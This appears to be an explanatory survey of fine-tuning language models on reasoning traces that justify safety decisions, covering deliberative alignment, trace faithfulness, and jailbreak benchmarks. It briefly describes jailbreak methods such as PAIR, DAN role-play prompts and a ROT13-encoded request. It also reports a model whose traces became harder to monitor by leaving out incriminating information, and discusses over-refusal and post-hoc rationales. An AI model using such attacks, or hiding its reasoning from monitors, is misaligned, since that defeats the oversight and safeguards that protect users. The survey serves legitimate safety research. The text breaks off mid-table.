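# Training language models on reasoning traces that give value rationales

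## What it means to train a model on written reasons

A language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict text. Developers then adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that show what they want. The simplest examples pair a request with a good answer. Others also include the reasons for that answer, such as the norm that applies, the values at stake, and how those values weigh against each other. The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) covers the broader practice of training on curated reasoning, which it calls chain-of-thought fine-tuning, and credits the practice with substantial improvements in mathematics and code.

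Ethics and safety are a harder case than arithmetic. Developers hope that a model will learn a norm from the reasons and apply it to situations the examples never covered. But a model can give the right answer to a moral question and an excellent reason for it, even if the reason played no part in producing the answer.

### One request, three kinds of example

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write a reference to give a new landlord and sign it with the name of a former manager who doesn't know about it. The developer wants the model to decline to sign the manager's name but still help the tenant.

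An answer-only example contains the request and a short reply, such as "I can't sign this for her, but I can draft a message asking her for a reference." An example with a user-facing explanation also includes reasons in the reply, in this case that the manager has not agreed and that the landlord would be relying on her word.

The developer can instead place text before the short reply: "The letter would carry the manager's name without her consent. The landlord would rely on it and might be misled. The tenant's need is real, and an honest request to the manager could meet it. So decline the signature and offer to draft the request." This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the user may never see it.

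A value rationale is any passage that justifies a choice by a norm, a value or a moral principle. Both the explanation to the tenant and the trace contain one. A reasoning trace is defined by its position rather than its content, so a trace that only plans the wording of a reply contains no value rationale.

The position of a rationale matters because a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. When the model is in use, a rationale can influence the answer only if it comes first, but training on rationales that follow the answer can still change the model's answers. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned three small models on commonsense questions, with rationales from a larger model. On one question set, GPT-2 scored 63.1% after answer-only training, 67.2% with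 rationales before the answer and 70.9% with rationales after it. In the last set-up the model answers before it writes the rationale, so the gain must come from a change in how the model gets directly from question to answer. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) trains only on the justifications and computes no training loss on the answer. It also cites earlier work on vision tasks where answer-first training did worse than training without reasoning, so the benefit is not general.

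A refusal given without a reason is consistent with many rules, such as never writing references, never writing to landlords, or never signing for someone else. A stated reason indicates which rule applies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, formed the impression that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone. It is still an open question whether a network trained on a sentence learns the rule that the sentence expresses.

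### How the examples reach the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. When those texts are reasoning traces, another model, called the teacher, usually writes them. The model trained on them is called the student.

A teacher writes better value rationales with instructions in front of it. These might come from a specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave; Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is one. The developer then deletes the instructions and trains the student on what remains, so that it learns to behave as if it had read them. This is context distillation. Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for teaching models to cite a safety policy in their traces, makes use of it. For a fixed set of instructions C, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines the quantity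 to minimise as

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀(X | C) is the distribution over texts X of the original model (the teacher) with the instructions in the prompt, p_θ(X) is the distribution of the model under training (the student) without them, and D_KL measures how far apart the two are. Training the student to imitate texts the teacher wrote is equivalent on average, because the two losses differ only by a term that does not depend on the student's parameters. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) generalises the method by letting the developer also reword the student's prompt and keep only part of the teacher's output, such as the reply alone, which yields answer-only data.

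In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces and answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) distinguishes graders that score each step from graders that give the whole output one score. If the score depends only on the answer, training does not directly reward the trace for being true or even relevant.

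### The two parts of the loss

Write x for the prompt, r for the reasoning trace and a for the answer. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to lower a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the example text:

L(x, r, a) = −log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

The first part is low when the model assigns the trace a high probability given the prompt, and the second when it assigns the answer a high probability given the prompt and the trace together. Each part is a sum with one term per token, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *CASE*, a study of how to make answers depend on traces, starts from this loss (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

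If a trace has 400 tokens and the answer has 40, the loss has 440 terms, and about 91% of them come from the trace. *VCORE* (2025) gives the standard loss, which divides the total by the length of the text, so every token has the same weight. The imbalance can be much larger. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset for image-and-text models in which the average trace is 150 times as long as the average answer, so more than 99% of the terms come from the trace.

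Developers can correct for this. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, average the loss within each part before combining them:

(1 − λ) × (mean loss per trace token) + λ × (mean loss per answer token)

At their setting of λ = 0.5, each answer token in the example would count ten times as much as each trace token. Perek and colleagues also average the loss within each part, then lower the trace's weight as training goes on. This raised one model's score on science questions from 80.2% to 82.6%. A safety classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) is trained with separate loss terms for its reasoning, verdict and explanation.

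But the 91% is a share of terms, which doesn't measure how much the model learns from them. Most tokens in a trace are easy to predict, and *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) attributes the main training signal to a minority of tokens with high loss, many of them words that mark a turn in the argument. Quite early in training, the model probably stops learning much from a trace full of stock phrases about what the user is asking, however many terms the trace contributes.

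For value rationales, the bigger issue is that the model can learn the second part without using the trace. In the tenant example, the trace ends with "So decline the signature", and the model can predict the reply from that conclusion. It can also predict the reply directly from the request, since a request for someone else's signature already implies a refusal. Both routes lower the loss. Wang and colleagues call the direct route a shortcut, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning does nothing to prevent it.

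### Three things the training could teach

The model may learn only to imitate the style of the reasons. It would then write about consent and reliance whenever a request seems to raise an ethical question, without changing its decisions. Because nine-tenths of the loss terms are in the trace, this is an easy way to lower the loss.

The model may instead learn to give different answers directly from the prompt. Its behaviour has then changed, perhaps for the better, but the trace doesn't produce the answers. The model would decline the signature with the trace, without it, or with other text in its place. This is a realistic possibility. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations at the last token before the trace. On most tasks, these predicted the eventual answer with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5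 is chance and 1 is perfect). Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier had found often flipped the answer, so the early signal was at least partly a cause of it.

Developers usually hope that the model's answer will come to depend on its reasoning. In the trace, the model notes that the manager has not agreed, and it refuses for that reason. It would have written the letter if it had noted in the trace that she had approved the draft.

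All three can produce the same good test score. Suppose a model handles 95 of 100 test requests well. If it would have handled 95 well before training, training may have changed only its style. If the test requests resemble the training examples, the model may have learned only to link "sign it in her name" with refusal. A grader that reads the trace may also give extra marks for fluent moral language.

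Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe the possible relations between prompt, trace and answer as causal structures. In a causal chain, the prompt shapes the trace and the trace alone shapes the answer. In a common-cause structure, the prompt produces both, with no link from trace to answer. In full connection, the answer depends on both prompt and trace. They found that GPT-3.5 Turbo showed different structures on different tasks. On mathematical word problems, it scored 74.2% with its own traces and 1.8% after the experimenters replaced the numbers in them. When it added long numbers, its answers depended little on its traces. Replacing the numbers in the traces lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, whereas a wrong suggestion in the prompt lowered it to 22.8%. Bao and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning tended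 to weaken the causal structure, so fine-tuning on reasons can't be assumed to strengthen it by default.

### Tests that tell them apart

Four kinds of experiment can separate these outcomes. The table gives the result to expect from each, if one outcome held in pure form.

| Test | Only the style changed | Direct answers changed | The answer depends on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the same answers without traces | Trace training gives no better decisions than no training | Answer-only training does about as well | Trace training does better, at least on cases that need weighing |
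| Cut or swap the trace before the model answers | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | Answers change with the trace |
| Change the traces in the training data and keep the answers | New wording, same decisions | Little change in decisions | Decisions on new cases shift or get worse |
| Pose out-of-distribution scenarios, unlike the training examples | Good reasons, old behaviour | Good behaviour may fade as the wording and setting change | Good behaviour extends as far as the trace applies the norm correctly |

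Reasoning traces can help a model a great deal even when their content has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. A model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0% of test mazes, while one also trained on traces of a standard search algorithm solved 79.9%. That gain doesn't show that the model had learned to search, because a model trained with the correct solution to each maze but the trace from a different one solved 83.3%. The equivalent in ethics would be to put a passage on medical confidentiality before the reply about the forged reference. Mazes are very different from moral questions, and these models had no earlier training on language, so the result is a reason for caution about what a comparison with answer-only training can establish, not a forecast for value rationales.

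Many current models already write traces before any ethical fine-tuning, and *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines how such models can stop producing usable traces after training on data without them. Answer-only training is therefore also an imperfect control because comparing it with training on value rationales may confuse the effect of adding the rationales with the effect of losing a general habit of reasoning.

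Tests on the finished model avoid that problem. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, inserted mistakes into them, reworded them and replaced them with rows of dots. How much the answer relied on the trace varied by task. The tests that cut traces short showed that the trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on easy science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

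Removing a trace tests whether the model needs it, while swapping in a contrary one tests whether the model follows it. Wang and colleagues compared an untuned Qwen3-8B model with a version that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning on traces. Both answered about 96% of a set of easy science questions correctly. Replacing the trace with dots changed 54.2% of the untuned model's answers and only 2.4% of the tuned model's. Yet a trace that argued for a different answer still changed 82.6% of the tuned model's answers. The tuned model could therefore answer from the question when the trace held nothing useful, but it usually followed a contrary argument when there was one. Tuning did not make every model less sensitive to losing the trace. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, the share of answers that changed with dots rose from 4.2% to 5.8%.

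Out-of-distribution scenarios come closest to what developers care about. The maze model solved 79.9% of familiar mazes but none of one open, cave-like type, even though it had trained on correct traces. For the tenant example, a fair test would change the role as well as the topic, say by having the model fill in an expense form that needs a colleague's approval. Success would be evidence that the norm transferred, but it would not show whether the model relied on its written reasoning, because a habit of answering directly from the prompt can also generalise widely.

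### Internalisation, recitation and faithfulness

Internalising a norm means following it in new situations without being given it in the prompt, which is much harder than reciting it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures the gap between reciting and following by asking a model, as an observer, which action in a scenario is right, then placing it in a matched scenario as the agent and logging what it does. A model can condemn an action as an observer and then take it as the agent. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) likewise found that the values models endorse only weakly match the values their choices express in concrete scenarios.

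Improvement after context distillation does not prove that the student absorbed the content of the instructions. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) replaced task-specific material in the teacher's prompt with generic instructions to be brief, decisive or critical, and performance still rose substantially in some cases. An experiment that puts a constitution in the prompt needs a similar control, in which the prompt asks for care but mentions no norms.

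Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the decision. Wang and colleagues' survey separates it from plausibility, the mere appearance of coherence. The CASE study gives a formal version, in which a process is faithful if the prompt affects the answer only through the trace:

p(a | x, r) = p(a | r)

This condition is useful to test, but it is weaker than what most people mean by a real reason. In the tenant example, the answer might depend entirely on the trace's last line, "So decline the signature", while the sentences about consent and reliance had no effect. A model that fixes its decision early and then writes reasons to fit it is doing post-hoc rationalisation. But Lanham and colleagues point out that reasons that come after the decision may happen to be accurate, and that reasons that come before it may still misdescribe the process. A trace can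 also help a model reach a correct answer without being a valid derivation of it, a point that *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) makes about school mathematics.

A model can give faithful reasons for its actions without having internalised the norm it cites. It may quote a norm in its prompt, obey it and accurately explain why, but sign a letter the norm forbids when the norm is removed from the prompt.

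The reverse case is more troublesome. Suppose that after training, the tenant's model gets requests unlike any in its examples, such as a student's request for a doctor's note or the expense form with the missing approval. With no norm in the prompt, it always declines to sign for a person who has not agreed, so it has internalised that norm. But its traces always give a different reason, that the document would mislead its reader. Experimenters then vary one feature at a time. When the reader already knows the full story, the model still declines. When the absent person has approved the text, it signs, even if the contents would badly mislead the reader. The decision therefore depends on consent rather than the stated concern for the reader. Anyone who relied on the traces would expect the model to refuse to write a misleading letter that the manager had approved, but it would write the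 letter.

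## Deliberative alignment: reasoning traces that cite a safety policy

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before it answers. OpenAI introduced the method in *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) for its o-series reasoning models, which include o1 and o3. Models at the time still complied with some malicious requests and refused some harmless ones. OpenAI attributed both problems to training that made models respond instantly, even to borderline requests, and infer the policy from large sets of labelled examples instead of reading it directly.

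### From policy text to training data

The procedure has six steps.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It takes prompts sorted by safety category and adds the policy text for the relevant category to the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's message.
3. The model writes a trace and an answer for each prompt. With the policy in front of it, it can refer to specific passages.
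4. A reward model (a model that scores outputs) judges the results with the policy in view, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
5. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, traces and answers.
6. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model, still with access to the policy, scores the model's new outputs.

No human writes any of the traces or answers.

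Steps 2 to 5 are a form of context distillation, with the important difference that the traces quote the deleted instructions. Pieces of the policy therefore remain in the training data, and the loss on the trace trains the model to recall them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), at the University of Maryland, give their prompt for generating such traces in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They asked the teacher to cite relevant excerpts, leave out irrelevant sections, and treat the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user". Under their policy on crime, the model must refuse to explain how to launder money but may give a historical account of how famous hackers worked, so a model that recalls both rules has grounds for helping as well as for refusing.

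In the tenant example, a model trained on policy citations might write only that the policy forbids impersonation. Another model might write that the manager has not agreed and that the landlord would be misled. Both are value rationales, but the policy citation is less useful in situations the policy's drafters did not foresee.

### The encoded request

OpenAI published a shortened trace from o1 to show the result. The user's message is in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The user tells the model to answer the request in plain text without printing the decoded message.

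In the trace, o1 first decodes the message letter by letter. The user runs a porn site and wants a payment method that the police can't track. The model reasons that running the site might be legal, but it takes the wish to avoid the police as a sign of wrongdoing. It then consults the policy and classifies the message as a request for help breaking the law. Finally, it returns to the instruction to answer in plain text, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses in one sentence.

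Either decoding the message or reasoning about the policy could explain why o1 refused. A model that had to answer immediately might not have worked out what the user wanted. But once a model had decoded the message, ordinary refusal training might have been enough to make it refuse. An experimenter could test this by keeping the decoded request in the trace, removing the passage about the policy, and checking whether o1 still refused.

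### Using principles as labels or as text

Developers had used written principles to train models before deliberative alignment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, often following written guidelines, and the developer trains the model towards the answers those people prefer. In Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, an AI system applies a list of written principles to produce the training labels. OpenAI argued that in both methods the principles shape the labels, but the model never learns the principles.

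OpenAI also contrasted its method with Self-REFINE, in which a model revises its draft answer at inference time by following fixed steps. Self-REFINE gives the model time to reason, but the model has not learned a safety policy to apply. Deliberative alignment includes the policy in the training text, and the model decides which parts are relevant.

Despite this difference in the data, a model trained on labels may infer the principle behind them, and one trained on citations may learn only to recite the policy.

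### The original claims and later comparisons

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three of the leading models of 2024. It used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that testers combine with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training. It also used XSTest, which measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to eliminate jobs at a company. OpenAI reported that o1 improved on the other models on both tests. Improving on both is a stronger result than improving on one, because any model can resist more attacks by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI also reported strong generalisation to out-of-distribution safety scenarios.

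But besides having different safety data, o1 reasoned before answering and was more capable than GPT-4o, so comparing the two could not show what the policy citations contributed.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, ran a more direct test on two open models with 8 billion parameters each. They trained one copy of each model on policy-citing traces for 500 harmful requests, and another copy on the same requests with a stock refusal. They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. Under this attack, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct complied with 44.4% of harmful requests before training, 38.0% after training on the traces and 37.1% after training on the stock refusals. For Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, the figures were 84.0%, 79.9% and 51.4%.

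The stock refusals therefore did at least as well against attacks, and far better for Deepthought-8B. They also made the models much less helpful on XSTest. Every training request was harmful, so a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing everything.

Jin and colleagues also trained on traces built from a short general rule and a few illustrative cases. Attack success under PAIR fell to 30.5% for LLaMA and 78.6% for Deepthought, both lower than with the detailed policy. Their explanation is that a long list of rules makes a model match requests against the listed hazards and overlook unlisted ones.

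Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used a larger and better balanced set of 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. They fine-tuned three models with and without traces that justify the safety decision. These traces need not cite a policy, so the experiment tests safety reasoning in general.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | XSTest over-refusal |
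|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers only | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Answers only | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answers only | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |

The traces cut over-refusal in all three models and sharply cut attack success on StrongREJECT in two. They made little difference on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used as their out-of-distribution test. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *RAPO* that trained safety reasoning often fails against complex attacks, where it takes up a smaller share of the trace. Nguyen and colleagues also tried preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Without any reasoning,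 this method gave lower attack success than the traces on both benchmarks for all three models.

Together, these experiments support OpenAI's claim about over-refusal better than its claim about generalisation. Reasoning seems to help a model recognise that a request is harmless, but it helps less when an attacker has disguised a harmful one. However, the models are small, and the comparisons leave out the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's pipeline.

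OpenAI has since changed what it trains its models to do after they consult the policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) keeps the fine-tuning on policy reasoning but uses a graded reward instead of training the model to either refuse or comply. The model earns reward for helping, even indirectly, and loses reward for unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was substantially more helpful than o3 and safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends.

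By September 2026, resistance to jailbreaks had improved again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI credits new robustness training, so the gain is not specific evidence for training on policy-citing traces. Astra's traces were also harder to monitor, because the model had more control over what it wrote in them and was less likely to include incriminating information. A trace that cites the right policy is therefore weaker evidence of how a model decided than it might have seemed in 2024.

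### Seven teachers and six students

In OpenAI's version, the model learns from traces it wrote itself. Pathmanathan and Huang studied how well the method works when a separate teacher writes the traces. Their seven teachers were QwQ-32B and six reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, and ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The six students were instruction-tuned chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and no training in long reasoning. Pairing each teacher with each student gave 42 pairs.

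The prompts came from the collection behind *STAR-1* (2025), which matches about 41,000 requests with safety categories and policies. The safety classifier Llama-3-Guard-8B removed harmful answers before training and judged the students afterwards, so any blind spot it has would affect both the training data and the results. The tests were WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT and DAN. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that users had circulated online, many of which tell the model to play a character without rules.

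Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. The table shows results for two students after supervised fine-tuning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Pathmanathan and Huang used eight of its subjects.

| Teacher | Llama 3.2 1B: WildJailbreak attack success | Qwen 2.5 14B: WildJailbreak attack success | Qwen 2.5 14B: MMLU score |
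|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.7% | 35.4% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 20.0% | 22.2% | 27.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21.4% | 17.8% | 59.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 11.0% | 9.8% | 57.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 44.1% | 15.4% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 25.6% | 21.0% | 75.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 47.3% | 19.3% | 64.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 20.4% | 54.2% | 58.7% |

The 8-billion-parameter teacher gave the best safety result for both students. The 70-billion-parameter teacher more than doubled the attack success rate against the small Llama model, and six of the seven teachers left that model less safe on this benchmark than before training. QwQ-32B also left the largest Qwen model less safe. These failures presumably come from the traces themselves, or from how well they suit a given student. Bad answers in the data probably don't explain them, because the classifier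 had already filtered the training answers.

Sharing a pretrained model with the student doesn't explain which teacher works best either. The best teacher for the Qwen student was a Llama model, though one of the other teachers had started from the same pretrained model as the student.

General ability depended more clearly on the teacher's size. Qwen 2.5 14B lost 48 to 57% of its general ability, by Pathmanathan and Huang's measure, when it learned from the smallest teacher. It scored 44.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87.1% after training on traces from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It scored 27.4% on MMLU, barely better than guessing among four options. Although the training set consisted mainly of safety prompts, the student seems to have picked up the small teacher's weak reasoning and applied it to other tasks too.

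### Unsafe answers that cite the policy

The students learned to write like their teachers, even in many cases where they went on to comply. Pathmanathan and Huang show two answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student to a request, framed as science fiction, for ways to make a virus deadlier. In one, the student refuses, citing safety policy. In the other, it also consults a policy, but the wrong one. It checks the policy on harassment and hate speech, finds nothing hateful in the request, and concludes that it may comply.

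In a stranger example, the small Llama model is prompted to play an amoral character and explain how to rob a bank. The student correctly identifies the policies on violence and crime, but becomes confused while reasoning about what they require and ends by promising a detailed and unfiltered answer that it never gives. The classifier marks the response as unsafe anyway, so some of the measured failures are broken reasoning rather than useful help for a criminal. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen student still brought up a rule against publishing private information when it discussed the fictional virus.

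These failures were not consistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For a substantial share of the prompts where a student's first answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight responses were safe, so the student could apply the norm to those requests.

### Tracing the unsafe answers to the original student

Pathmanathan and Huang suspected that the unsafe answers were left over from before the student's safety training. They call this earlier version of the student the base model, although it was already a chat model that refused some requests. To test this, they ran both versions on the same prompt and response and measured how much the two differed.

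Their first measure is the average KL divergence. At each position l in the text, each version assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If P is the trained student's distribution and Q is the base model's, the divergence at that position is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. If the trained student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 0.79 (using natural logarithms). If the two versions agree exactly, it is zero. The measure for a whole text of L tokens is the average over its positions:

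(1/L) Σ D_KL( P(· | t_<l) ‖ Q(· | t_<l) )

Here t_<l stands for all the tokens before position l.

The second measure, latent similarity, compares the models' internal states. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. Pathmanathan and Huang took the vector for the last token of the response from the trained student, h_FT, and from the base model, h_base, and computed the cosine of the angle between them:

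(h_FT · h_base) / (‖h_FT‖ ‖h_base‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. By the last token, each model has processed the whole prompt and response, so the vector can carry information about all of it.

Unsafe responses had lower KL divergence and higher latent similarity than safe ones. This means that when a student complied with a harmful request, its predictions and internal state were closer to those of the original model. The distributions showing this difference come from one pair, a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 14 billion, tested on DAN. Broader evidence comes from using the measures to choose between answers.

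### Choosing the best of eight

For each prompt, the trained student writes eight responses. The base model then processes each one, and the procedure returns the response with the lowest latent similarity to the base model. The procedure doesn't retrain the student or use an outside judge.

The table gives the average change compared with taking the first response. All figures are relative, so a cut of 28.2% would bring an attack success rate of 20% down to about 14%. A negative cut means more attacks succeeded, and a negative loss means ability improved.

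| How the response is chosen | Cut on DAN | Cut on WildJailbreak | Cut on StrongREJECT | Loss on GSM8K | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Highest self-certainty | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% | −6.0% | 5.8% |
| Highest KL divergence from the base model | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| Lowest latent similarity (layer 12) | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

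Choosing responses at random had almost no effect, so the gain comes from the measure rather than the extra attempts. Self-certainty is high when a model's predictions strongly favour particular tokens, and it can help identify correct answers in mathematics. Selecting by it here made the students much less safe. Their most confident responses were more often harmful, as one would expect if they had learned to comply earlier, and with more practice, than they learned to refuse.

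Pathmanathan and Huang used layer 12 for every model. Picking the best layer for each model and benchmark gave larger cuts of 42.2%, 47.5% and 56.3%, but that requires knowing the results in advance, so they treat those figures as an upper bound.

After reinforcement learning, the layer-12 method still cut attack success by an average of 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0% across twelve pairs, all with students of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The results for KL divergence at this stage are unclear because the summary figures show it raising attack success on DAN by 14.2%, while the individual results for the twelve pairs average out to a cut of about half.

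These results fit the explanation that unsafe answers come from the base model, but the evidence for it is correlational. A refusal full of policy citations is unlike anything the base model wrote, so it would score as distant from the base model whatever caused the unsafe answers. The losses on GSM8K and MMLU are another reason for caution, since on harmless questions the response furthest from the base model is often worse. Pathmanathan and Huang did not measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gain may have come from a general preference for refusals. A stronger test would replace the trained student's internal states with the base model's partway through a response and check whether a refusal turned into compliance.

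The selection test is better evidence of how deeply the students learned the norm. Selection could not help a student that had fully internalised it, because all eight responses would already be safe, and would rarely help one that had learned only the style of the traces, because all eight would usually be unsafe. A cut of about a third means that on many requests the student could produce both safe and unsafe responses, so training had made refusal more likely but not reliable.

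The "deep" in the study's title contrasts with "shallow" safety training, which affects only the first few words of an answer, so an attacker who gets past those words meets no further resistance. Pathmanathan and Huang attacked two of their student models with PAIR, which, unlike a fixed list of jailbreaks, adapts to its target. Attack success fell from 68% before deliberative alignment to 18% after it for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. Choosing the best of eight left the rates almost unchanged, at 18% and 66%.

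It is less clear that the reasoning traces cause the mixture of old and new behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied their selection method to ordinary chat models, using the pretrained versions for comparison, attack success changed by less than 3% on every benchmark. They suggest that the leftover behaviour is a by-product of adding reasoning to a model that lacked it. But those chat models had received their developers' full training, whereas the students had three passes over one safety dataset, with updates to a small set of added weights. The study lacks a control group of students trained on the same answers without the traces. If those students also alternated between refusing and complying, the main cause would be light fine-tuning in general rather than the policy citations.

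## How much of a trace's content matters: short, templated and wrong traces

A trace that cites a safety policy is longer than a bare refusal, makes the model consider harm before answering, matches the format that reasoning models already use, and gives specific reasons. Developers who train on value rationales expect the reasons to contribute to the result. Researchers have tested how much they contribute by shortening traces, reducing them to checklists, and replacing them with wrong ones.

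### Long traces without safety training

DeepSeek made R1-70B by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with thorough safety training, on long reasoning traces. Comparing the two models therefore shows how learning to reason at length affected safety. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave both models harmful requests from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, then used a safety classifier to narrow the results to 350 pairs of responses. GPT-4o judged Llama's response safer in 45.7% of the pairs and R1-70B's safer in 32.3%.

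So learning to reason at length did not make the model safer. Any loss of safety may have come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the reasoning, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is unrelated to safety.

Jiang and colleagues also changed models' traces without further training. R1-7B, a smaller model in the same family, gave safe responses to 36.4% of StrongREJECT requests when it reasoned normally. Forcing it to begin with an empty trace raised this rate to 99.7%, and raised the rate on WildJailbreak from 49.6% to 89.2%. Making the model reason for longer than usual raised the rates only slightly, to 42.2% and 52.0%. R1-7B could evidently refuse most of these requests, but its reasoning often led it to comply. This fits other evidence that safety decisions often form early.

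Jiang and colleagues then built a training set, also called SafeChain. R1-70B wrote five responses to each of 50,000 prompts, and they kept only prompts where all five were safe, which left 40,000 examples with traces. For comparison, they trained on the same prompts with plain answers from GPT-3.5. The table gives the results for R1-7B, and higher is better in every column. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

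| Training data | StrongREJECT: safe responses | WildJailbreak: safe responses | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| SafeChain, with traces | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Plain answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |

Training on the plain answers made the model much safer but much worse at programming. The two sets had different teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. But the main benefit of the SafeChain traces seems to have been preserving the model's ability to reason about other things.

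### A thousand traces that cite a policy

SafeChain's traces mention safety without citing a policy. *STAR-1* tests whether a smaller set of policy-based traces works better. Its team collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1, with the relevant policy in its prompt, wrote a trace and answer for each request.

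GPT-4o then scored every example from 0 to 10 for being safe, using only the relevant rules, and reasoning soundly. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. To keep the set varied, the team removed examples from over-represented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

Training on these examples raised the average share of safe responses across five R1-distilled models by 40 percentage points and lowered their average reasoning scores by 1.1 points. The safety gain shrank from 54.5 points for the smallest model to 27.7 for the largest, which had less room to improve.

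A 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 93.3% of the time after training on STAR-1 and 70.6% after training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples. The STAR-1 team credits policy-based reasoning and strict filtering. Filtering seems to matter, since training on 1,000 lower-scoring examples gave 83.9%. But every request in STAR-1 is harmful, while more than half of SafeChain's are harmless, so over-refusal may explain some of the gap. Two models trained on STAR-1 refused an average of about 31% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Adding 915 harmless examples to the training data cut this to about 22%, but also lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0% to 90.3%.

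The team also trained models on the same answers with the traces removed. The table gives the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Trained with traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
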